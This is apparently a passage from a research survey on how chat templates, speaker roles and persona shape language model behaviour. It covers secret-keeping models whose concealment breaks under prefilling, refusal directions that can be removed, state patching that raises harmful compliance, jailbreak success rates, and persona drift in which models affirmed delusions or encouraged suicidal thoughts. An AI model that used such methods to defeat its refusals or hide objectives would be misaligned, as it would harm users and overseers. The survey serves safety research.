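Most simulated users in AI research are instead chat-tuned models instructed to act as users and write the user's lines in the assistant's turn. Because the assistant header stays in place, this method tests how a model plays a role on request, not how the user role token affects it.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured how well models stay in the user's role. Each test began with a user asking a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The model being tested then wrote the user's next message, and failed if it supplied an answer, as a helpful assistant would.

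Across 2,000 questions, GPT-4o mini, when prompted to play the user, stayed in that role in 80% of conversations. A chat-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did so in 63%, and GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, in only 39%. Three models trained on real users' messages stayed in the role in 91% to 98% of conversations. Two of them started from the same base model as the chat-tuned Llama, so size doesn't explain the difference.

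The test has a weakness, because a real person might well offer a guess when the assistant asks for one. Naous and colleagues report no human score on the test, but their other measures show the same gap. A detector of AI-written text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 78% to 80% for messages from models trained as users and at most 3% for those from prompted assistants. The prompted assistants also rarely ended a conversation.

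A further experiment suggests that the failure comes from the weights rather than the assistant header. Naous and colleagues trained user models from both base and chat-tuned versions of Llama and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The models that started from base versions predicted users' messages better. Among those that started from chat-tuned versions, the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter one (27.25 against 18.45). Chat training had evidently changed the weights in a way that further training on users' messages didn't fully undo.

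But before any of this extra training, the chat-tuned Llama models predicted users' messages better than their base models did. On one large set of conversations, the 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 98, and its chat-tuned version had 26. This agrees with the *Magpie* result that chat-tuned models have learned roughly what users write. Chat training may improve a model's ability to predict what users ask while harming its ability to stay in the user's role when the assistant asks for help.

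A model playing a prompted character can also answer in role while its other behavior reflects knowledge the character lacks. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) describes simulated people whose prompts say they have never heard of a particular real item. In 96 questions to each of two models, no simulated person claimed to know the item. Their ratings of such items still showed traces of the model's knowledge, including in GPT-5.6 models.

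### Secrets that only the assistant keeps

A concealed fact is useful for distinguishing the assistant from the network, because the network must have access to the fact to act on it, while only the assistant has a reason to hide it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. They hypothesized that a model is more likely to disclose this kind of secret when it writes the user's turn, since training attached secrecy mainly to the assistant. On this view, the network stores the objective and can use it when writing any character.

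Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested the idea on chat-tuned models that they had trained to keep secrets. One model gave hints about a word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal it. A third gave advice that fitted a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret from the text these models produced.

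When the secret-keeping model wrote in the user's turn, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time for both the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The gender result is more informative because the model had learned the user's gender from the assistant's replies in training, yet revealed it when writing as the user. The model's knowledge had carried over to the user's turn, but its tendency to deny that knowledge had not, or not strongly enough.

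In the word game, by contrast, the auditor did poorly whichever speaker the model wrote for, because the training had strongly suppressed the English word. It did notably better when the researchers also had the model give the word in another language. The concealment extended to the user's turn because the token was suppressed, rather than through a character's decision to keep quiet.

The experiment can't show whether the model conceals its secret only when writing as the assistant, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the role. Supplying the first words of the assistant's own reply worked about as well, also with over 90% success in the same two settings. In the example that Cywiński and colleagues print, the first words of the user's turn were supplied too. Concealment may be shallow, like the refusals that fail once a harmful answer has begun. Showing that the user header has its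 own effect would require comparing the two roles without any supplied words.

*Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025), a study of models that accept both images and text, similarly found that current safety training covers the assistant's role better than the user's.

### A preference that appears in the user's words

The best evidence about whole-network traits comes from the coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues. The user reports the result of the flip, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still favored the outcome that led to the task it prefers. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Jord Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models from the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

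In this version, the coin decides between a harmless and a harmful task. The measurement uses only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" where the user's unfinished message stops, rescaled to add up to one. The bias is

B = average of [P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)]

so a fair coin gives 0 and certainty of the harmless task gives 1. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks make 100 pairs. Each pair appears in four versions that swap the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin, so that a liking for the word "heads" or for the first task cancels out.

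Base models stayed near 0 at every size, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Most chat-tuned models favored the harmless outcome:

| Chat-tuned model | Bias B | Probability given to the harmless outcome | Correlation with the assistant's own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 54% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 62% | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 83% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.58 | 79% | 0.42 |
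| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 79% | 0.47 |

The bias generally grew with model size, but it was larger in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 32-billion-parameter one. Gemma 3 4B slightly favored the harmful outcome, and the reason is unknown.

For the last column, Nguyen showed each model the same pairs of tasks and measured which task in each pair it preferred when answering as the assistant. The models always chose the harmless task, but by different margins. Pairs with wider margins tended to produce more biased coins. This links the models' behavior in the user's turn and the assistant's turn more closely than a general preference for pleasant text would, although the correlations are moderate.

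The bias did not depend on the template's special tokens. Nguyen ran the test with the chat template, leaving the user's turn open, and without it, and the bias was not consistently stronger in either format. In the terms used earlier, W accounts for much of the effect, and G has no consistent sign. If the template were a strict gate, chat-tuned models would have been as neutral as their base models in plain format. But the plain prompt printed in the paper begins with the label "Human", which is still some evidence that the text is a conversation with an AI.

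#### Where the preference comes from

OLMo, a family of open models, comes with saved versions from each stage of chat training, so we can see when the bias appears. For OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was about 0.10 in the base model, changed little through supervised fine-tuning, and rose to about 0.40 after direct preference optimization, a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model.

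OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same kinds of training stages but never acquired the bias. Its preference data compared the output of strong and weak reasoners, while the Instruct model's data compared replies in chats. Nguyen concludes that the bias comes from training on preferences about how an assistant should behave. This is plausible, but it rests on one uncontrolled comparison, and the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

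A second set of models came from research on emergent misalignment. These were chat models fine-tuned on conversations in which users made ordinary requests and received harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on the sports and finance advice reversed the bias, to −0.14 and −0.17 respectively, and fine-tuning on the medical advice brought it to about zero. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the sports and finance advice reduced the bias from 0.62 to about 0.11 without reversing it. The bias changed least in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

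Nguyen argues that if chat training had simply taught the models what users are like, it would have had the opposite effect. Safety training contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should predict more of them. The fine-tuned models also changed their predictions about users after training on only benign ones. The coin's bias follows the assistant's character in both the safety-trained and the fine-tuned models.

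This counts against a purely local assistant, but it allows two interpretations. The assistant could still be a character whose traits leak into other speakers' words, as Marks and colleagues suggested, or training could have given the network itself a preference, so that the character can no longer be separated from the predictor. Nguyen suggests training models to have distinct characters and testing whether each character's preferences show up in the user's coin flips. Nobody has yet tried the coin flip with people outside the conversation either. If a chat-tuned model also biased a coin flip between two strangers in a story, the bias would have little to do with users or assistants.

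## Measurements inside the network at the template tokens

Chat-tuned models showed the coin-flip bias with and without the template, but several refused far less often when the template was removed or a harmful answer had already begun. Researchers have measured what the network computes at the template tokens to find out why refusal depends on the format.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the internal state at that position, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer adds its output to the state. After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

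Information moves between positions through attention heads, and each layer has several. At every position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the ones before it, then copies in information from them in proportion to the weights. A token's state therefore cannot depend on the tokens after it.

A list of thousands of numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions. An activation direction, like those described for refusal and disclaimers, is an arrow in that space from one average state to another.

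Researchers look for a refusal decision in the template region because it follows the whole request and directly precedes the reply. The state at the last template token fully determines the probabilities for the first word of the reply, so if a model opens one reply with an apology and another with "Sure", its states at that token must differ by the last layer. The same is true of a base model at the last token of any text without a template. A refusal signal at the last template token is therefore not by itself evidence that training tied refusal to the template. It is more informative to measure how early in the layers the signal appears, whether it passes through the other template tokens, and what happens to refusal without them.

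### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat-tuned models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its internal state at every template token after the request, in every layer. For token position i and layer l, they computed

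r(i, l) = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests)

Llama 3 8B has five tokens in this region and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate directions, one for each token at each layer. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that most affected refusal on a small validation set while changing other behavior least.

Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and often wrote text that the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 marked as unsafe.

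This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but weak evidence about where in the text refusal happens. Arditi and colleagues looked for candidate directions only at the template tokens, so their search couldn't have found a better one at the words of the request. They also added or removed the chosen direction at every token position, not just at the template.

Later studies also measured at the end of the prompt. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares each request's state with the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth-from-last token in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama 3 format, that token closes the user's message. The word "assistant" comes two tokens later, so it can't influence the state there.

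Refusal may have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety or policy grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Steering with any of these directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found whole families of directions that can control refusal. A single direction is therefore useful for measuring refusal but probably doesn't fully describe the mechanism.

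### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Chat-tuned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages for the two kinds of request could reflect whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish how chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B encode harmfulness from how they encode refusal. They compared the last token of the user's message with the last token of the template region. At both positions the model has processed the entire request, and only the closing template tokens separate them.

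They chose these positions because of a behavioral result. When they left out the closing template tokens and kept the rest of the template, the models refused fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench:

| Model | Refused, full template | Refused, closing tokens left out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 37.1 points |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 16.7 points |

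Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed the closing tokens. That seems too strong, since all three models still refused most of the requests when those tokens were missing. The exact drops in refusal rate are also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues detected refusals by phrase matching, which would count a reply that merely extends the user's message as not refusing. A model might also write the missing tokens itself and then refuse, which would hide some of its dependence on them.

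#### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

To see what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues used a model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. They first averaged the states for requests that the model had handled correctly. For any other request with state h, they then computed

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of answered harmless requests)

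where cos measures how closely two states point the same way. A positive s means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. The mistakes switched sides between the two positions:

| Request | At the last token of the message | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | resembles refused harmful requests | resembles answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | resembles answered harmless requests | resembles refused harmful requests |

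The model's hidden states at the end of the user's message cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template cluster by how the model is about to respond.

The second half of this result is partly guaranteed, since the state at the last token must reflect the coming refusal by the last layer. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2 the pattern appeared in early layers, where it wasn't guaranteed, while in Llama 2 it appeared only in later ones. The first half isn't guaranteed at all and is the more interesting finding. It means a model can represent harm fairly accurately at the user's last word and still answer. The curves are averages, so they don't show that this is true of every request.

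#### The inverted question

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the message, the same way Arditi and colleagues had computed the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests also made models refuse, so a refusal test can't distinguish the two directions.

They therefore designed a question that separates judging a request harmful from refusing it, because each leads to a different answer. After a request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", they asked the models whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. The correct answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the models toward "Certainly", as though they now judged the request dangerous. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

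The harmfulness result is the stronger of the two because the answer changed to a word that models normally use when they agree to something. "No" was already the right answer without the refusal direction, so the models may have kept giving it because the direction pushes toward refusal words or because it has no effect on this question. Either way, adding the refusal direction didn't make the models judge the request harmful, as it should have if the two directions encoded the same thing.

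Harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Some attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests weaken the refusal signal but leave most of the harm signal in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector that performed about as well as the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B, or better. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports a similar split among attention heads, with some in the middle layers still responding to harmful content even when an attack succeeds.

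So assessing harm doesn't require the assistant header, at least in these three models. The closing tokens seem to matter more for connecting that assessment to a refusal, but some refusals persisted without them, which shows there is another route.

### Template-anchored safety

Leong and colleagues tested how much of that connection passes through the template region. Their hypothesis, "template-anchored safety alignment", is that safety training teaches the network a shortcut. Because the same few tokens come before every reply, the network would learn to base its decision on the information gathered at those tokens and rely too little on the request.

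They used six chat-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To analyze the networks, they paired harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with harmless requests of the same length in tokens.

#### Where attention goes

For each attention head, they added up the weight that the last position gives to the region R, which is either the request or the template region, and averaged it over the requests. The shift for layer l and head h is

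δ_R(l, h) = (average weight on R for harmful requests) − (average weight on R for harmless requests)

When the request was harmful, some attention heads moved much of their weight from the request to the template. In all six models, the distribution of shifts had a long positive tail for the template region and a long negative tail for the request. In one head of Llama 3 8B, the weight fell mainly on the word "tea" for a harmless request about types of green tea, and on the word "assistant" for a harmful one.

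The two tails are largely the same finding. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any weight it moves away from the request must go to other tokens, and most of those are in the template region. Attention weights also show only where a head draws information from, and that information may not affect the reply.

#### Swapping states between two requests

The next experiment tested causation with activation patching, which runs a network on one input while replacing some of its internal states with those from a run on another input. If the output changes, the replaced states affect it.

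Leong and colleagues used a compliance score to quickly estimate whether a model was about to comply. They averaged the last-layer states at the last token position for harmless and for harmful requests, took the difference between the two averages, and scored a state by its projection onto that difference. In cross-validation, the score separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy.

They then ran each model on a harmful request, replacing what the heads read from one region with what the heads had read there during a harmless request and leaving the other region unchanged. They excluded the last position because changing it would alter the score directly. They patched the most important heads first, then added more, and tracked how far the compliance score moved toward its harmless value.

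Patching the template region in a small number of heads changed the score substantially. Patching the request had little effect, and in most models a wide gap remained no matter how many heads were patched. The last position apparently gets most of the information that determines the score from the other template tokens, and little directly from the words of the request.

Two caveats apply to these results. First, the score comes from examples labeled by the type of request, so it could reflect the model's assessment of harm, its decision to refuse, or both. Second, the states at the template tokens get their information about harm from the request, so the patching shows the route that information takes, not where it originates.

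Leong and colleagues also tested actual replies instead of the score. While a model answered harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard set, they replaced the states at the template positions with those from a harmless request, leaving the harmful requests themselves unchanged. A separate model judged whether each reply complied. Compliance rose to match or exceed that achieved by three established attacks. The contrast was greatest in the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted the other attacks fairly well. Leong and colleagues infer that what looks like stronger safety training may be heavier reliance on the shortcut. The intervention requires access to the network's internal states, so nobody can apply it through a hosted chat service.

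### Why refusals fail, on this account

To explain ordinary attacks, which change only the text of the request, Leong and colleagues placed a probe at every layer and each of the five template tokens in Llama 3 8B. A state counted as "harmful" if it fell on the harmful side of the midpoint between the averages for harmful and harmless requests.

At each of the five template tokens, a smaller share of states counted as harmful when an attack succeeded than when it failed. In failed attacks, the share at the last few tokens, from "assistant" to the final line break, started low, rose sharply in the middle layers and leveled off near the value for an undisguised harmful request. In successful attacks, it rose only modestly. On this account, a disguised request succeeds when information about harm doesn't collect at the template tokens in time.

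This appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that the harm signal mostly survives such attacks, but the two groups measured different tokens. Zhao's harm signal is at the last token of the message. Leong's probes are at the template tokens, where Zhao found that the network's states differ mainly by whether the model will refuse. A probe trained there on harmful and harmless requests probably detects the coming refusal as much as any assessment of harm. If so, both groups observed the same failure, in which the network registers the harm but this doesn't lead it to refuse.

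#### Detaching safety from the region

Leong and colleagues then tested whether the same signal could be used to protect a model outside the template region. They applied the probes from the end of the template to the first 50 tokens of replies. Probes from the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama 3 8B, distinguished harmful from harmless replies with fairly high accuracy at all of these positions. Unlike the header probes in *Any-Depth Alignment*, these probes didn't need a new header in the middle of the reply.

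In the final experiment, software used the probe to check each new token's state as the model wrote. If the state looked harmful, the software added the harmful direction to it, which tends to trigger a refusal. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | Normal generation | With the check in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM, a handwritten prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
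| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG, machine-generated suffixes | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR, requests rewritten by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The check lowered the success rate in every case where the attack had worked at all. PAIR, which produces fluent requests, remained the most successful attack against both models. The comparison covers only attack success. A method that adds a refusal signal whenever a probe fires could also block harmless replies, and whether the method is practical depends on how often this happens.

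The check also changes only the model's output, not its weights, so the learned shortcut remains. Leong and colleagues acknowledge this and present the check as a proof of concept. They don't claim that every aligned model has the problem. Training data that happened to include defenses against such attacks, or training methods that suppress harmful features directly, might have prevented it in some models.

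### Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version

The studies of refusal at the template tokens analyzed chat-tuned models, so they can't show which of their findings result from chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version using a crosscoder, a tool that describes two networks' internal states with one shared list of features.

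The crosscoder takes the states of both models at the same token, in the middle layer, layer 13. An encoder converts the pair into a list of activations f_j, one for each feature j (the paper calls them latents). Only about 100 of these are above zero at a typical token, so each should stand for something fairly specific. A decoder then rebuilds each model's state as a weighted sum:

h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j(base)

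h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j(chat)

Both sums also include a constant. The activations f_j are the same for both models, but each feature has two vectors, one per model. Training on a mixture of web text and chats adjusts the encoder and the vectors until the rebuilt states are close to the real ones.

To find what chat training added, one compares the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ_j = ½ · [1 + (‖d_j(chat)‖ − ‖d_j(base)‖) / max(‖d_j(chat)‖, ‖d_j(base)‖)]

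If a feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's states, its base vector shrinks to zero and Δ is 1. Δ is 0 if the feature helps only with the base model's states, and 0.5 if it matters equally to both models. Minder and colleagues called features with Δ above 0.9 "chat-only".

#### The artifact

The original crosscoder kept activations sparse with a penalty that grows with each feature's activation and with the lengths of its vectors. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too.

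If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink the feature's base vector to zero, because keeping the vector would improve the rebuilt state by less than it would add to the penalty. This is called complete shrinkage. The other problem, latent decoupling, arises when the crosscoder describes the same concept twice, with a chat-only feature for the chat model and a combination of other features for the base model. The penalty is no higher for the duplicate description, so training doesn't discourage it.

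To detect these cases, they found the multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature that best explains the base model's states, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. This ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models share. Most of the 3,176 features that the original method labeled chat-only failed this test.

To fix this, they enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalize vector length. Nearly all the chat-only features found this way passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One responded to questions about the model's own feelings, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of requests that the model refuses.

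#### Features at the template tokens

In the corrected crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. These tokens include the markers throughout a conversation, not only those just before a reply.

The 40% figure alone may not mean much. A chat-tuned model has to learn what the markers are for, and a base model may hardly have seen them, so new features are likely to appear on those tokens even if nothing important about the assistant's behavior happens there. Minder and colleagues therefore also ran a causal test.

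They built hybrids of the two models. Each hybrid starts from the base model's state at the middle layer, swaps in or adds something from the chat model, and runs the result through the chat model's upper layers. They then measured the gap (KL divergence) between the next-token probabilities of the hybrid and those of the real chat model over 512 conversations. The gap was more than three times as large in the first nine tokens they scored as over the full replies, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that chat training changes the start of a reply most.

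Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap in the first nine tokens of a reply and 59% over full replies. Among the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap in the first nine tokens, while adding the other half closed 6%.

To test the template, Minder and colleagues used a hybrid with the chat model's states at template tokens and the base model's states everywhere else. The remaining gap was 0.507 in the first nine tokens and 0.239 over full replies. This hybrid closed the gap as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly better. Chat states at a few template tokens therefore recovered roughly half of the difference at the start of a reply. The calculation excluded the first word of every reply because this hybrid would always predict it almost exactly right.

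They conclude that much of the chat behavior is concentrated in the template tokens but that this is "not the complete picture", since a sizable gap remained. Every hybrid used the chat model's upper layers at all positions, so the test covers only what the two models compute differently in the lower half of the network. Some of what the template tokens recovered may also come from repairing states that the base model computes badly because the markers are unfamiliar to it. Repeating the test with speaker labels in ordinary words would help show how much comes from this repair.

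The crosscoder's reconstruction errors still contain a lot of information about how the chat model behaves, especially later in a reply. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept created by chat training from an existing one that now activates in different places. This matters for the template because chat training might have attached an existing concept, such as refusing, to a new cue.

### Locating a decision

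Researchers may be able to read a decision at one token position even though the network made it elsewhere or also holds it at other positions. Suppose that information about harm passes from the request to the end-of-turn marker, then to the word "assistant", and then to the last line break. A probe could detect the information at all three tokens, and replacing the state at any one of them could change the reply. An experimenter who tested only one might conclude that the network makes the decision there.

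Leong's patching avoids part of this problem by comparing two regions and showing that one matters much more for the last position, but it doesn't show why the template tokens matter. Chat training might have tied refusal to those particular tokens. Alternatively, the network might gather information about a request at whatever tokens follow it, which happen to be the template's. Replacing the header with an equally long stretch of ordinary text would weaken refusal under the first explanation but mostly preserve it under the second. Zhao and colleagues deleted the closing tokens without replacing them, which doesn't distinguish the explanations because deletion also removes the signal that the user has finished.

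The models' small size is another reason for caution. Zhao's largest model has 8 billion parameters, Leong's has 9 billion, and Minder's main comparison is at 2 billion. Leong and colleagues suggest that reliance on the template region may depend on a model's size. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they intervened at every position in the text, so their results can't show whether the largest models also rely on the template region.

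## Measurements of persona and speaker when the role tags stay in place

A chat-tuned model begins its reply as an assistant in large part because of the network's states at the template tokens, but correct tags may not be enough to keep it in that character. To find out, researchers have left the template intact and measured inside the network which character the model is writing and which speaker it attributes a passage to.

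### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona in the chat-tuned models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B (with thinking turned off) and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, ranging from editor to leviathan, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model rated how fully each reply adopted the role, and the researchers dropped replies that didn't adopt it. They then averaged the model's internal states over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

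They also collected 1,200 replies from each model as its ordinary self, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". At every layer, they then computed

axis = (average state as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

All of these replies came after an ordinary assistant header, and the models could write as either the consultant or the ghost after the same header.

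As a check, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors vary most. In all three models, the leading direction had characters such as bards, ghosts and hermits toward one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from the evaluators' end, but in the middle range on the next nine directions. The leading direction also closely matched the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. So the main way characters differ inside these networks is roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

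On ordinary chat replies, the directions in this space of characters together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal state. The rest probably reflects what a reply is about and how it is worded.

Adding the axis to the models' internal states, or subtracting it, changes their behavior, so the axis does more than describe those states. When told to act as a debugger or a lawyer, the models usually accepted the role while still calling themselves AI systems. When their states were pushed away from the assistant end, they more often took on the character's identity completely. Qwen, told that it was a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

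### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the public base version of Gemma 2 27B, feeding it the role-play replies that the chat-tuned version had written. The role vectors from the two networks were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Because both networks processed the same text, this shows that the base model distinguishes a bard's replies from a consultant's, but not that it would behave like the chat-tuned model.

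In a more informative steering test, they took the axis from the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base models' internal states, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end produced more speakers in supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the opening invited a self-description, the steered base models more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful.

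Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that the idea of being an AI becomes associated with it during chat training. This fits the persona-selection view, in which chat training selects a character the network could already produce.

### Conversations that move a model away from the assistant end

Lu and colleagues then tested whether a model stays at the assistant end when nobody asks it to play a role. Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt.

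Replies stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held in all three models and with all three simulated users. Lu and colleagues call the movement away "persona drift".

Much of the movement seems to be a response to the user's latest message rather than a slow slide. A regression on that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the one before. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models at the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own sensations and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away.

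A conversation can also move a model's position back to the normal range. In one example, Qwen began as an information broker for insider traders and answered unethical questions in that role. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

#### Drift and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether models that drift from the assistant end behave less safely. The first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, and the second asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

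The model gave harmful answers more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant. Moving away from the assistant end therefore seems to make harmful behavior possible, and the new character determines whether it happens.

#### After long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues saw only slight drift in coding conversations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a larger change after real coding work. They collected 57 sessions from people using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied the session so far, asked the model an unrelated question about itself, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

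A judge model scored each answer from 0 (not like an assistant) to 3 (fully like one). In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. For example, one model, asked for its favorite programming language, chose Python after the coding session but said after the filler that it had no preferences. The gap often appeared at the earliest point measured and didn't steadily grow.

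The two results are compatible because Lu's team measured the coding replies themselves, while Ding's team measured answers to personal questions asked after the coding. A model can write code as a standard assistant and still answer a personal question more like a colleague would. The filler may also inflate the gap, since pages of nonsense could make a model unusually stiff. Ding's team found that shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the history of one particular session is probably not the cause.

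A short exchange restating the assistant's identity brought back its usual manner in nearly all the models measured, but the placebo controls suggest that inserting other text may work as well.

### Limiting the movement

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum for the network's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal state at a token, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the position is above τ, the second factor is zero and the state doesn't change. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the state the same. They set τ near the typical position of the default assistant and applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

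They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to take on a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without the cap, the three original models gave harmful replies to these prompts 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of question came without a character. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It did not measurably lower scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

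The 60% reduction is probably somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and minimums and chose the best one using these same prompts and benchmarks. Even a 60% cut from such high starting rates would leave harmful replies to roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts.

They separately replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the cap, it answered the same messages more cautiously. In another, Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts; with the cap, it recognized the user's distress. There were only a handful of these cases, and the users' messages were fixed in advance.

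The largest of these three models has 70 billion parameters, and none of them reasoned before replying, so the axis may behave differently in today's larger reasoning models. In these three, the assistant header doesn't fix the character, which counts against the strict gate hypothesis. The result fits better with the evidence hypothesis, in which the text of a conversation can outweigh the template.

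### Which speaker the network attributes a passage to

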